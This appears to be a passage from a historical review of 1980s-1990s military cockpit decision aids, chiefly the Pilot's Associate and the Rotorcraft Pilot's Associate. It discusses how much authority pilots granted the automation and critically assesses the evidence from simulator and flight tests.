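British engineers asked aircrew directly how much authority they would give a computer. In 1988, British companies and the Ministry of Defence's aircraft research establishment began a five-year project on a Mission Management Aid for single-seat attack aircraft. Davies, of British Aerospace, described it at a 1994 workshop in Cambridge, England, whose proceedings Wright Laboratory published. Nine aircrew watched the aid in a simulated ground attack. During the mission it warned of faults, offered new routes around missile sites, armed the weapons near the target and released chaff and flares when a missile radar acquired the aircraft. The aircrew then chose one of three levels of authority for each task:

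1. Do it and do not inform the pilot.
2. Do it and tell the pilot.
3. Do not do it until the pilot gives an instruction.

The nine aircrew put all basic monitoring at level 1. Eight wanted the computer to wait for an instruction before changing the route, and two worried that it did not consider everything they normally would, such as the weather. Most other tasks went to level 2, although one person wanted to keep attack and defensive options at level 3. Three questioned whether a machine should take defensive actions at all, and two had doubts about arming weapons. Davies concluded that the aircrew readily handed over fuel and time management but resisted giving the computer the same responsibility for the aircraft's position or for electronic warfare.

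The answers suggest that aircrew did not want a single level of authority for the whole machine, and that they cared about the possible harm of an error and whether the computer had the necessary information. But Davies described the session as a hands-off preview of a scripted scenario. It recorded what aircrew thought they would accept and did not measure how well they would have flown with tasks divided that way.

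Britain's later Cognitive Cockpit made graded authority part of the design. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, describes its "flexible autonomy levels" for assistance and automation. According to Miller and Dorneich, pilots could tell the computer about their plans and intentions during the flight, as in the RPA, instead of relying only on permissions set on the ground. The Cognitive Cockpit also monitored the pilot's physiological state, which the American associates did not.

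This monitoring grew out of concern about fast-jet pilots who become disoriented, lose track of the situation or are incapacitated. It could in principle detect an overload that a list of tasks would miss. But a pilot who has blacked out cannot approve anything, so the computer can then act only on authority that the pilot or the air force granted earlier. In normal flight, the Cognitive Cockpit let the pilot decide how much freedom the computer had for a task and change that decision during the mission.

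Germany's Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA) assisted military transport crews but left nearly all the actions to them. Lenz and Onken's *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (2000) explains that the software compared the pilot's actions with two models, one of correct behavior according to handbooks and air traffic rules and one of the individual pilot's habits. When the pilot departed from the expected behavior, CAMA classified the difference as an error or an intention. It gave a warning and proposed a correction if it found an error, and changed its own plan to match if it found an intention. For example, if the aircraft was too close to the ground, CAMA warned the crew by voice and on the display and calculated an escape path.

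The crew could accept, modify or reject the routes that CAMA proposed. In the simulator, the software could also move the controls, but only when the pilot asked it to. Ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew a full mission three times in simulator trials in 1997 and 1998. Lenz and Onken reported that, on a questionnaire, these pilots rated CAMA as improving safety, efficiency and the chance of survival. The ratings are better evidence that the pilots liked the arrangement than that it made them safer. The researchers flew CAMA in an aircraft in March 2000.

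CAMA's civil predecessor, the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY), took a lack of objection from the crew as acceptance. Wittig and Onken described it in AGARD's *Combat Automation for Airborne Weapon Systems* (1993). When the crew left the flight plan, CASSY warned them. If they did not react within a certain time, it treated the deviation as intentional, tried to identify the reason, and reported its inference to the pilots. If they did not object, it accepted the inference as correct and could revise the flight plan. A revised plan also stood unless the pilots corrected it.

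In an early simulator test, a pilot turned toward a new waypoint to avoid a thunderstorm without telling CASSY or air traffic control. CASSY recognized the new waypoint and passed it to the flight planner, so the pilot did not have to enter it. Treating silence as agreement saves a busy crew some work, but a crew may also be silent because it missed the message. CASSY would then have the wrong plan and treat it as accepted.

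France's designers ruled out this ambiguity, at least in principle. Amalberti and Champigneux told the Ingolstadt workshop that Dassault's Electronic Copilot would only propose decisions, never take them itself. Of all these designs, it gave the pilot the clearest control but reduced workload the least, since the pilot would have to respond to every proposal.

### The effect on monitoring and awareness

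Researchers studying adaptive automation worried that a pilot who handed over a task would lose track of it. Parasuraman and colleagues quoted McDaniel's example of a critical function, such as flying close to the ground, that a computer performs well but not perfectly. A pilot who watches it constantly can step in about a second after a failure, but one who is doing something else needs several seconds to notice the failure, diagnose it and decide what to do. The aircraft may not survive that long. The pilot therefore has to keep watching, so automating the task does not free the pilot's attention.

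The experiments that they reviewed gave only partial support to this concern:

- Wickens and Kessel (1981) asked people to detect a sudden change in how a control system behaved. They were slower when a computer was doing the tracking than when they were doing it by hand, perhaps because their hands no longer felt the change.
- Idaszak (1989) found that people who only watched an industrial process noticed alarms more slowly than people who also controlled it. But the passive group was watching a nature film at the same time and had to answer questions about it.
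- Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987) found the opposite in a task of assigning customers to queues. People caught more mistakes when they thought a computer was making the assignments, although they were really seeing a replay of their own earlier choices, which may have helped them.
- Kibbe and Wilson (1989) found no difference in how much people remembered from a simulated electronic warfare display.
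- Bortolussi and Vidulich tested an automatic altitude hold in a simulated helicopter. It improved performance and pilots reported a low workload, but they responded significantly more slowly to unexpected events while hovering.

Parasuraman and colleagues thought the harm might be limited to continuous control tasks. The helicopter result is the closest to the RPA's circumstances and shows why a lower workload score alone does not prove that an aid is safe. However, all of these studies compared manual work with automation that stayed on, so none tested a computer that took tasks and gave them back.

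Supporters of adaptive automation expected it to keep pilots involved and in practice, because they would do a task by hand most of the time and the computer would take it only at the busiest moments. But Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that nobody had reliably demonstrated this benefit in a laboratory, simulator or cockpit. They named Lockheed's PA as a system that might or might not avoid the problems of ordinary automation. They also doubted that a computer could measure workload well enough to time its help. A pilot with too much to look at may still have no trouble listening, and a computer relying on a crude measure could take away a task that the pilot was handling well.

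When tasks shift automatically, the pilot also has to keep track of who has each one. In the AGARD proceedings, Pipe warned the designers of Britain's Mission Management Aid that an aid could reduce the work of the mission but add the work of monitoring both the machine and the state of the partnership.

The associate designers replied that the pilot remained in charge. Miller and Dorneich accepted that automation could make an operator a passive observer who then had to take back control at the worst moment. They also thought the computer could save work only if the pilot gave up some direct control. They argued that the pilot authorized the computer's actions, usually on the ground, and could override or switch off the aid in flight. They considered this a moral requirement, because the pilot was responsible for what the aircraft did, and a practical one, because pilots often refused to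 use an associate they could not override.

The permissions deal well with the question of who has authority, but only partly with the concern about awareness. Being able to withdraw a permission helps only if the pilot notices that the computer is doing something wrong, and the researchers thought automation might weaken that ability. Advance approval can make noticing harder, because a crew that has approved three ways of sending a spot report still has to find out which one the computer is using. The RPA's buttons addressed awareness more directly than the permissions did, because they showed the crew at least the most important task on each side.

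More recent evidence also suggests that people can have authority over a task without being fully aware of the situation. *Joint ISR Collab with Autonomous Pilots*, a 2024 presentation, describes an exploratory experiment in which 27 people worked with an automated pilot in four modes and at two levels of task load. In the collision-avoidance mode, the human had authority over navigation and the computer suggested ways around enemy weapons, but it avoided them by itself if the human did nothing. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), which appears to report the same experiment, found that this mode performed more predictably and consistently. Under the heavy task load, however, only 44.4 percent of participants using it passed a question about the situation, compared with 70.3 percent when they used a waypoint autopilot. The size of the effect is uncertain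 because the difference amounts to about seven people on one question. The presentation recommends an adaptive autopilot that keeps the human engaged, much like the remedy Parasuraman and colleagues had described as promising but unproven.

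## What the Pilot's Associate demonstrations showed

The PA's designers had left some of their hardest questions to later tests with pilots, including whether a pilot would lose track of which tasks the computer was doing. By the end of 1990, three companies had demonstrated versions of the PA six times. The demonstrations showed that separate programs could work together on a simulated combat mission. But much of the software ran too slowly for a pilot to fly with it normally, so the results are better evidence of how the programs worked than of how they affected pilots.

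### Boeing and Lockheed

Boeing ran a separate project for DARPA and the Air Force. *Pilots's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) described its four prototype expert systems. The most important was the Crew Station Information Manager, which used information from a situation assessor, a mission planner and an integration controller. Boeing ran the programs on their own on a computer built for artificial intelligence work, and connected them to an engineering flight simulator. The name Demonstration One may be why Lockheed and McDonnell called their own first milestone Demonstration 2.

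Lockheed reached that milestone in March 1988, in a simulated cockpit. According to the Good Science Project, the software identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. The computers took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of the mission, which was six times too slow for real time.

The program's managers did not consider this a delay, because much of the software was not yet on the most powerful machines available. The choice of events was a more important limit. In their Wright Laboratory paper in the Ingolstadt proceedings, Lizza and three colleagues called the mission realistic but narrow, with events chosen to show the PA's breadth and not necessarily its depth. One stuck valve can show that the PA can respond to a fault with a new plan, but not how reliably it would diagnose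 other faults.

Lockheed held its next demonstration, Demonstration 3, in November 1989. The PA now had to reason from less perfect sensor data. Engineers had rewritten some of the programs in faster languages and moved certain expert systems to faster computers. According to Lizza and his colleagues, the system still ran about six times slower than real time. The mission was more complicated and the knowledge bases were deeper, so the additional reasoning probably used up the time saved.

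### McDonnell's ground-attack missions

McDonnell's first demonstration, in June 1988, was far slower. According to the AGARD paper on its system, one minute of simulated flight took about two hours to compute. At that rate, a 30-minute mission would have taken 60 hours, compared with three hours for Lockheed's. The missions were different, and McDonnell's team was still simulating the parallel computer for which it had designed the software. The software ran so slowly that engineers found it almost impossible to develop and test. The team had chosen a parallel design because studies had found that 70 to 90 percent of the operations in a rule-based system consisted of matching rules to facts, which many processors could do at once.

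According to the same paper, the "resounding success" of Demonstration 2 persuaded DARPA to aim for a system that could fit a real aircraft. "Resounding success" describes Lockheed's demonstration much better than McDonnell's, which had fully integrated software for only one mission segment.

McDonnell's engineers then had five months to rebuild their system for an extra demonstration, called 2X, in February 1989. The goal was to complete the first three segments no more than ten times slower than real time, and the software ran in real time. The team tried it in a full cockpit inside a 40-foot dome, with a detailed view of the outside world.

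In the 2X scenario, a single aircraft with the capabilities of an F-15 crosses the front line at 200 feet and 450 knots to attack a column of tanks. An unknown missile radar appears ahead, and the PA plans a route around it. A message then redirects the aircraft to tanks elsewhere, so the PA plans a low route that uses the terrain for cover. As the aircraft approaches, the PA selects a radar map, then an infrared sensor, and finally the sensor on a Maverick missile. Just after the pilot fires, another missile site appears, and the aircraft is already within its range. The PA plans a quick escape, highlights the most dangerous site and shows when that site could shoot.

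In the AGARD paper, Lizza, Banks and Whelan warned against taking the speed of 2X at face value. They called the system a "functional skeleton". Its speed depended partly on the precomputed danger map, and a harder set of threats could have slowed the route planner significantly. The only claim they considered credible was that the improvement since June had been impressive.

For Demonstration 3, in October 1990, McDonnell simulated pairs of advanced Navy F/A-18s. The engineers could choose between a strike on a fixed target, such as a fuel store, and an attack on tanks, and could vary the threats, weapons and weather. The events included enemy aircraft, missile launches, sensor failures and the two F/A-18s rejoining each other. This made it a broader test than 2X, but it concentrated on finding and attacking the target. Two functions that directly concerned the pilot, an assessment of what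 the pilot was aware of and an error monitor, had still not been built.

| Demonstration | What the team simulated | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed, March 1988 | A narrow part of an air-to-air mission | About 6 times slower than real time |
| McDonnell, June 1988 | One of six ground-attack segments, fully integrated | About 120 times slower |
| McDonnell, February 1989 | A ground attack with a new target during the flight | Real time, with the danger map prepared beforehand |
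| Lockheed, November 1989 | A more complicated air-to-air mission | About 6 times slower |
| McDonnell, October 1990 | Attacks by two aircraft under varying conditions | No figure given |

McDonnell also built two smaller prototypes to study how the PA should behave when it was short of time. A faster computer would not fully solve this problem, because several threats could still arrive together. The second prototype had to handle three situations that required different response times. It was designed to give the best answer when it had enough time and an acceptable one when it did not. To do this, the program tracked its deadlines and used them to decide which pieces of knowledge to apply. The engineers used these ideas in designing the later PA software.

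Both teams had finished their first-phase simulations by 1991, but the term "full-mission" overstates the scope of those simulations. Lockheed's first demonstration and McDonnell's last one each concentrated on part of a mission. The Air Force planned Demonstration 4, a piloted, real-time simulation of a full mission, for the next phase.

### One pilot and a recorded mission

Rouse and Hammer published the most detailed evaluation of the PA's behavior. They wanted to test whether the PA chose the right information for a pilot and to try out a method for finding gaps in its knowledge. Their only subject was a retired Air Force pilot.

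In the simulated mission, four advanced fighters escort eight F-15E fighter-bombers to an enemy airbase. The F-15Es fly low along a planned route while the escorts stay high and try to draw off, chase away or destroy enemy aircraft. After the attack, the F-15Es look after themselves.

This mission was a replay, so the pilot did not fly it and could not change anything that happened. A live run would have been several times slower than real time, so engineers stored the messages that the computers exchanged during an earlier run and sent them to the display computers at the original times. This made the demonstration more reliable and showed how the PA would look at full speed.

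The pilot commented on the displays during the replay, and the experimenter asked about any choices that looked questionable. Rouse and Hammer later watched the mission again and examined the stored messages to find the causes. They identified 22 problems in 37 minutes. These examples come from their log:

| What went wrong | What caused it |
|---|---|
| The display did not meet the pilot's need to know where cooperating aircraft were | The PA could not represent that need |
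| The display did not meet the pilot's need to see later parts of the route | The PA could not represent that need either |
| The PA announced tasks it had taken over when the pilot could already see the results | It had no model for deciding when an announcement was useful |
| The display changed to a side view for every missile evasion | The PA did not consider whether the missile came from the ground or from high altitude |
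| The map changed to its maximum range | The PA did not choose a range just large enough to show the route home |
| Symbols were cut off at the edge of the screen | The PA used the wrong value for the size of the display |

The display size was the only wrong parameter Rouse and Hammer found, which surprised them because engineers had set so many values by hand. Nearly all the other problems involved something the knowledge base did not represent. Rouse and Hammer therefore thought the existing models had done well, since most of what the engineers had planned for worked acceptably. For example, the PA correctly selected the displays for the engines, fuel, weapons, sensors and electrical system.

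This is weaker evidence that the stored values were correct than it seems. The pilot could notice a wrong value only if the mission used it and it visibly affected a display. For example, an error in the information required for an emergency landing would not have appeared during a successful escort mission.

The count of 22 also includes at least six log entries that repeat earlier ones, so there were no more than 16 different problems. These varied in seriousness. Two entries concerned a map that had zoomed out because no threats were nearby, and Rouse and Hammer thought pilots would understand this with experience. Not knowing the position of a friendly aircraft could matter much more in combat.

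Rouse and Hammer traced many of the gaps to decisions that the designers had not realized the computer needed to make. For example, the designers had thought carefully about when the PA should take over a task, but they had not treated telling the pilot as a separate decision. Engineers also kept adding functions during development, and often learned only through use that a function was not always appropriate. Other decisions relied on too few inputs, as with the side view for missile evasions. Rouse and Hammer suggested counting the inputs behind each decision as a rough measure of whether a knowledge base was improving.

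Rouse and Hammer used their method for tracing errors backward less than they had expected. When the PA could not represent the information the pilot needed, there was no rule to correct, so they had nothing to trace the error back to.

The replay was also better at revealing faults than at confirming that the PA was right. If the pilot accepted a display, this meant only that the pilot had noticed nothing wrong. Rouse and Hammer had hoped to strengthen the test by suggesting displays that, according to the PA's rules, the pilot did not need, because a rejection would support the rules. They found it difficult to invent such suggestions during the replay.

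The person who flew the recorded mission was not an expert pilot and had selected some displays just to show what the system could do. The retired pilot complained about some of these choices as though the PA had made them. Rouse and Hammer found it hard to tell manual display choices from the PA's unless someone watched the menus continuously.

The planners' output could also hide errors in intent inference. If the tactics planner proposes an evasive turn and the pilot accepts it, the turn becomes an active plan and the PA displays the information the turn requires. The display would be correct even if the PA could not have recognized the same turn from the pilot's use of the controls. This failure would show only when a pilot began the turn without a proposal.

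Rouse and Hammer acknowledged that one pilot and one scenario were too few for definite conclusions. A pilot less familiar with the PA might have noticed other problems, and another mission would have used different parts of the knowledge base. They suggested continuing to test for as long as new types of problem kept appearing. The last entry in their log, about the route home, recorded a new problem, so the replay gave little reason to think they had found every problem.

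### The effect on pilots

Lizza and his colleagues wrote in 1990 that preliminary studies and subjective evaluations indicated "significant potential benefits". They thought the PA was especially promising for working out how a fault or a new threat would affect the mission, replanning routes and helping aircraft get back into formation. But they gave no measurements of these benefits and left experimental validation to Demonstration 4. Pomeroy and Irving published test results that same year in a paper about the diagnosis software in system status.

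The demonstrations showed that several expert systems could share information about a fault or threat, produce a plan and give the pilot coherent help during a mission that the engineers had prepared for. They did not establish that pilots with the PA would survive more often or hit more targets, or that a range of pilots could work with it at full speed. Lizza and his colleagues noted that Lockheed's two missions had required little action from the pilot, so these missions could hardly test how well the PA kept up with someone making independent decisions.

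There is even less reason to assume that the PA would have coped in missions its developers had not scripted. Rouse and Hammer found important gaps in a mission that the developers had chosen and recorded. An enemy trying to surprise the pilot would probably have exposed more. Edward Gliatti of Wright Laboratory, who evaluated the 1991 AGARD symposium, noted that developers had tried pilot aids only in laboratory simulations. He thought that nobody could assess the technology's near-term effect on aircraft design until more programs reached flight tests and pilots had reacted to them.

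The Air Force designed Demonstration 4 to supply some of the missing evidence. Pilots were to fly several fighter scenarios in real time so that the Air Force could measure how useful the PA was. Engineers were rewriting the software in C++ and planned to include processors of the kind used in aircraft. *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) describes how Lockheed's team combined combat simulations run entirely by computer with tests of individual programs, real-time performance tests and an evaluation with people operating the system. However, no published study appears to compare pilots flying the same missions with and without the PA.

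## What the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate tests showed

In February and March 1998, eight pilots flew missions in Boeing's simulator in Mesa, Arizona, some with the Army's associate software and some without it. They reported a lower workload with the software, and none turned off any of its display functions during the full missions. The Air Force's program appears to have lacked a comparison like this. A modified Apache then carried the RPA in flight tests from October 1998 until the following summer. The simulation provides better evidence of how the software affected crews, but most of it comes from the pilots' own ratings.

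### What the tests compared

A helicopter with the associate would also have better sensors, communications and targeting equipment than the Apaches the Army already flew. If crews performed better in it, the new equipment might be the reason. Two separate simulations helped distinguish the effect of the associate from that of the equipment.

Heers and Casper (1998) compared two equipment packages in *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation*. Four crews flew four scenarios that followed Army doctrine with each package. The baseline package had ordinary equipment, while the Advanced Mission Equipment Package (AMEP) had additional equipment and longer-range sensors. After each run, the pilots rated their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening around them) and completed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on perceived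 workload. They reported lower workload and better awareness with the AMEP.

The AMEP was therefore useful even without an associate. If Boeing had compared the complete RPA with the baseline helicopter, it could have credited the associate with benefits that came from longer-range sensors.

Boeing's simulation avoided this problem by giving the crews the AMEP on every mission. The crews also had the Cognitive Decision Aiding System (CDAS), the associate layer, on half of the missions. This was a fairly demanding comparison for the CDAS, because the AMEP could already recommend a firing position and explain its choice.

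The comparison isolated the associate layer as a whole but could not show which part helped. If a crew found a safe route sooner, the route planner might have produced a better route, or the Cockpit Information Manager (CIM) might have displayed the map at the right moment. Miller acknowledged that both pilots and experimenters had difficulty separating the CIM's contribution from the rest.

### Eight pilots in the simulator

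The pilots trained and flew in fixed pairs, as Army crews do in the field. Over two weeks, they averaged 13.9 hours of classroom teaching and 10.8 hours of simulator practice each. They needed this time partly because people find it hard to judge an associate before using one. Miller and Dorneich later wrote that users often changed their minds about how they wanted to work with an associate after even a short time with a real one.

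The simulator had complete RPA cockpits inside a dome that displayed the outside world. People played the command post, the friendly artillery and one to three accompanying helicopters. They communicated with the crew realistically and could send orders that changed the mission partway through. This made the test much less scripted than the PA demonstrations.

Each crew flew two types of mission:

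| | Part-missions | Full missions |
|---|---|---|
| Number per crew | 14 | 4 |
| With the AMEP alone | 7 | 2 |
| With the CDAS added | 7 | 2 |
| Length of each | 20 to 50 minutes | 1 to 1.5 hours |
| Purpose | To exercise a particular function | To pursue a commander's objectives by any method the crew chose |

The part-missions could be fragmentary or somewhat unrealistic, because each had to create an occasion for a particular function. The team designed the full missions to be highly realistic. Each crew flew its two full missions with one set of equipment, then switched to the other. The team balanced the missions for complexity and varied which equipment crews used first, so that practice would not consistently favor one set.

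Together, the four crews flew 56 part-missions and 16 full missions, but each crew spent only two to three hours on full missions with the CDAS. That was long enough for the pilots to notice obvious irritations, but too short to show how they would use the associate after months of ordinary flying. They might have learned to work around its mistakes or come to rely on it too much.

### Workload

The NASA-TLX has six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and the person's view of their own performance. Average overall workload was 57 points with the AMEP alone and 46 with the CDAS added, about a fifth lower.

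Miller's team tested this difference with an analysis of variance. This method compares the average effect of the equipment with how much that effect varied from pilot to pilot. The result was

*F(1,6) = 11.524, p < 0.05*

The *F* value means that the first quantity was about 11.5 times as large as the second. With so few pilots, *F* had to exceed about 6 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Pilots and copilots did not differ significantly, and the benefit of the CDAS did not depend significantly on which seat a person sat in.

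The 6 in the formula indicates that the analysis treated the eight pilots as separate cases. However, the two members of a crew flew their missions together, so a mission that went badly could raise both their workload scores. The eight sets of ratings therefore probably provided less independent evidence than eight separate cases would.

Mental demand was lower with the CDAS, and Miller counted it among the four subscales that showed a clear benefit. The other five subscales had these results:

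| Subscale | AMEP alone | With CDAS | *F* | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 54.5 | 40.3 | 12.0 | Yes, at the 5 percent level |
| Temporal demand | 62.1 | 45.7 | 14.1 | Yes, at the 1 percent level |
| Effort | 62.6 | 48.5 | 20.5 | Yes, at the 1 percent level |
| Frustration | 52.8 | 45.6 | 5.0 | No, but close (*p* about 0.07) |
| Own performance | 35.0 | 42.1 | 2.4 | No |

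The lower physical demand fits the designers' expectation that automatic page selection would save button presses. The drop in temporal demand is relevant to the overload that both associate programs set out to reduce.

Testing six subscales separately makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. If the team had applied a strict correction for this, the difference in effort would still have been significant, but temporal demand would have narrowly missed the threshold and physical demand would also have missed it. The overall workload result does not depend on this correction, but it is less certain where the CDAS helped.

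The performance subscale is hard to interpret. On the standard NASA-TLX form, a low score means that the person felt successful, so by that scoring the pilots felt slightly less successful with the CDAS. But Miller wrote that the averages "in all cases" showed a workload benefit from the CDAS, which would be true of this subscale only if the team had reversed the scoring. Either way, the difference was too small to be significant.

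The pilots answered more favorably when the team asked how effective they had been at four types of mission task, including zone and area reconnaissance. On a 1-to-5 scale, they rated themselves on average more than half a point higher with the CDAS.

These two results seem inconsistent, since both concern how well the pilots thought they had done. Miller suggested that when pilots filled in the NASA-TLX, they might have judged themselves against how well they should have done with the cockpit they had. A pilot with better equipment would then expect to do better, which could hide an improvement. This explanation is plausible, but neither rating shows whether the crews found more targets or avoided more missiles.

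### The display functions

After the last full mission in each condition, the pilots answered a questionnaire by marking a point on a line from 1 to 5. The team had decided before the simulation that an average of 3.5 would count as satisfactory for the CIM, so it could not choose a passing score to suit the results.

Three of the four display functions met the standard. The four functions selected pages, selected symbols, placed pop-up windows, and panned and zoomed the map. The pilots generally rated them between "of use" and "of considerable use". For the map, however, the pilots instead rated their situation awareness with automatic panning and zooming, from "terrible" to "excellent", so the four scores are not strictly comparable.

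The questions about how often something happened also need care, because their scales ran in different directions:

| What the pilots rated | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Average | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the associate activated "actions on contact" when appropriate | Never | Always | 4.15 | High |
| How often it activated that task when the crew meant to fly past | Never | Always | 2.40 | Low |
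| How often they overrode or corrected symbol selection | Always | Never | 4.50 | High |

The pilots reported that they overrode or corrected the four display functions between "seldom" and "now and then". They did so notably less often for symbol selection than for the other three.

A low number of overrides is encouraging, but it does not prove that the remaining choices were correct. A busy pilot might tolerate a poorly placed window because moving it would be harder than reading around it, or fail to notice that the CIM had removed a useful symbol. The questionnaire could not record mistakes that pilots missed or corrections they forgot making.

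The pilots also thought the CIM frequently provided the right information at the right time, and they rated its behavior as almost always predictable. These favorable ratings were for the CIM as a whole, and some individual functions were weaker. Miller's list of planned improvements began with more predictable and accurate window positions and included finer control of the map's panning and zooming.

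The pilots could turn off any display function, but all eight left every function on throughout the full missions with the CDAS. Miller took this as a sign that they trusted the CIM and found it useful.

The pilots' choice is better evidence than a polite answer on a questionnaire, because they had to fly with what they chose. But it is fairly weak evidence for each function. The pilots were taking part in a test of the CDAS, so they may have felt they ought to leave it on. A pilot who disliked a few of the map changes might also reasonably have kept automatic zooming and corrected it when necessary.

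### Inferring the crew's intent

Intent inference covered only "actions on contact", the response to an unexpected enemy. Pilots gave it an average score of 4.15, meaning they thought the associate frequently activated this task when their intentions or the situation made it appropriate. They scored false activations at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then".

These ratings do not provide an error rate. To calculate one, the team would have had to record every encounter with an enemy, establish what the crew intended, and count how often the computer was right. The number of false activations also depends on how often crews choose to fly past a threat. If they almost always responded, the computer would have few chances to make this mistake, even if it were bad at telling the two intentions apart.

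The ratings also cover more than intent inference, because either the Crew Intent Estimator or a sensor detection could activate "actions on contact", and a pilot might not know which had activated it.

The Task Network could activate "actions on contact" when the sensors detected an enemy vehicle, before the pilots had done anything that suggested a response. If the crew decided to fly past the vehicle, the activation would be false, but the Crew Intent Estimator would not have caused it. Similarly, a correct activation might show only that the sensors had found the enemy. The score of 4.15 is therefore better evidence that the complete system usually recognized contact than that it could infer intent from behavior.

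The illuminated buttons that displayed the computer's beliefs about current tasks received high ratings for usefulness:

| Information on the button | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Mission context | 4.4 |
| Pilot's main task | 4.3 |
| Copilot's main task | 4.3 |
| Associate's main task | 4.0 |

A rating of 4 meant "of considerable use". Some pilots complained of too little training with the buttons, so the ratings might have been higher with more practice. The button for the associate's own task had the lowest score, although it addressed the concern that pilots might lose track of what the computer was doing. The pilots may have found it less useful because the simulated associate could not yet take tasks from the crew as its designers intended.

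Miller concluded that an associate did not have to infer a pilot's intentions perfectly to be acceptable. He thought the CIM's predictability and the buttons might have made the pilots more willing to tolerate occasional mistakes. The ratings are consistent with this explanation, but the simulation did not test it, because Boeing did not run comparison missions in which the associate made similar mistakes but the pilots had no buttons.

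### What the simulation left untested

The most important missing function was task allocation, so the 11-point reduction in workload must have come from other parts of the CDAS, such as the planners and the automatic displays.

The simulation also could not show whether pilots would lose track of their work when the computer reassigned it. Pilots in Boeing's simulator knew that the computer might change a map or a page, but they did not have to keep checking whether it had taken over a report.

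Self-reported awareness would not fully answer this question either. In the earlier equipment study, Heers and Casper found that the pilots' awareness ratings were significantly related to three of the NASA-TLX workload subscales. Pilots may have understood more when their workload was lower, but those who felt less busy may also have been more confident in their understanding, even if they had missed something. A stronger test would be to stop the mission and ask the crew where the threats were, or to introduce an event and measure how quickly they responded.

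The organizations that evaluated the RPA also had a strong interest in its success. Greta Robertson of McDonnell Douglas, the developer, and Keith Arthur of the Army, the sponsor, presented the evaluation program in 1995 in *Measuring the Benefits of a Complex System*. *A Mid-Point Evaluation Of The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate*, by Esquibel, Swinsick and Arthur, came two years later, also from McDonnell Douglas and the Army. Boeing ran the 1998 simulation, and Miller and his coauthor worked for Honeywell and Boeing, which had developed the CIM together.

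This arrangement was practical because the developers understood the system and the Army knew what it wanted from a helicopter. The results may still be right, and the team took precautions by using the same AMEP in both conditions, varying the order of the missions and setting its passing score in advance. But the pilots always knew whether they were using the CDAS, and they may have guessed what the developers hoped to hear. This is more likely to bias ratings than measurements such as the time needed to send a report.

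Miller wrote that the team was still analyzing quantitative performance data and would publish them in a later paper. Benes and Robertson presented Boeing's results at the American Helicopter Society's annual forum in 1999, in *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*. But Miller's later review with Dorneich, in 2006, still cited the 1999 paper about user acceptance as an example of associate systems improving human performance and reducing workload. The user acceptance paper supports the claim about workload, at least as the pilots experienced it. Its evidence for better performance is much weaker, because it reports only the pilots' opinions of how effective they had been.

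### The flight tests

The modified AH-64D Apache Longbow first flew with the RPA cockpit on October 2, 1998, about three months late. Chan Morse flew from the rear seat while Jim Adkins monitored the flight from the modified front seat. According to Boeing (1998), they tested the aircraft for two hours near the company's Mesa plant. They hovered, flew forward, sideways and backward, and reached a top speed of 155 knots.

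This first flight tested the aircraft more than the associate. Flight International reported that it was meant to check how the special cockpit worked with the Apache. The crew had to make sure the modified helicopter was safe to fly before using the RPA to manage a mission. Boeing planned to start using the RPA as the main control system for the mission equipment later that month.

The test aircraft also had other new technology, including a digital flight control system, advanced night-vision equipment and a voice recognition system that let the pilot do many tasks by speaking. These additions made the demonstration more ambitious, but made it harder to tell whether the associate software was responsible for a good or bad flight.

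Boeing had scheduled the full demonstrations at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona for January and February 1999, but they took place that summer. When Boeing (1999) introduced the RPA to the press on July 26, the helicopter had flown for more than 90 hours, and the company planned about 50 more. The program included simulated combat missions. Journalists, officials and military leaders came to Yuma to fly in the prototype.

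Boeing (1999) reported in October that two months of testing at Yuma had ended and that the helicopter had completed more than 91 successful flights. The company also reported more than 44 demonstration flights in July and August. It said the system could help with routes, fuel calculations and flying the aircraft. In simulated battle, the RPA could identify and rank targets, choose firing positions and coordinate which helicopter should attack each target.

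Accounts differ on how long the 91 sorties took to fly. Lopez, writing in Flight International the following year, placed all of them within the two months at Yuma. Miller and Dorneich described more than 90 flight tests and a test series that lasted twelve months, so Boeing's figure of 91 may be the total for the whole year. If the helicopter flew the planned total of about 140 hours in 91 sorties, the average sortie lasted about an hour and a half, and the demonstration flights in July and August made up nearly half of all the sorties.

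The difference matters because a demonstration flight may not be a controlled test. A visitor can see the software produce a new route without anyone measuring whether the crew would have found one as good without it. Boeing did not explain how many of the 91 sorties tested the CDAS or what made a sortie "successful". A flight could count as successful because the aircraft completed its planned maneuvers, even if the associate made several mistakes.

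Still, the flights were a significant advance over the PA, which had run only in simulators. The RPA's engineers put an associate in a helicopter and demonstrated it during simulated combat missions, so the software had to work with the aircraft's equipment and produce suggestions while the crew was flying.

The flights provide less evidence about whether the associate improved a crew's performance. Boeing's public announcements included no workload scores, rates of false activation or comparison between the CDAS and the AMEP alone. Boeing also did not report whether the engineers had added the task allocation that was missing from the simulator. Robertson presented the flight program to the American Helicopter Society in May 2000, in *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*. Miller and Dorneich later cited the paper for the twelve-month series of flights, but used the earlier simulator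 study to support their claim that associates helped people perform better.

Boeing announced no failures from the flights and gave no reason for the delays. Miller and Dorneich wrote that in associate programs generally, teams at different companies were often tempted to develop their parts separately and combine them near the end, an approach that "rarely proved effective". Each part depended on the others. A route planner could not give good advice if data fusion had put an enemy in the wrong place, and a good route was of little use if the interface displayed it too late.

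The RPA was vulnerable to this problem because its contractors worked in at least seven states. Late integration could help explain why the flights began behind schedule, but the new flight controls and other equipment might also have caused delays. At the public demonstration in July 1999, Boeing said that the RPA was still in development and would need more tests before the Army could put it into service.

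## Why neither system entered service

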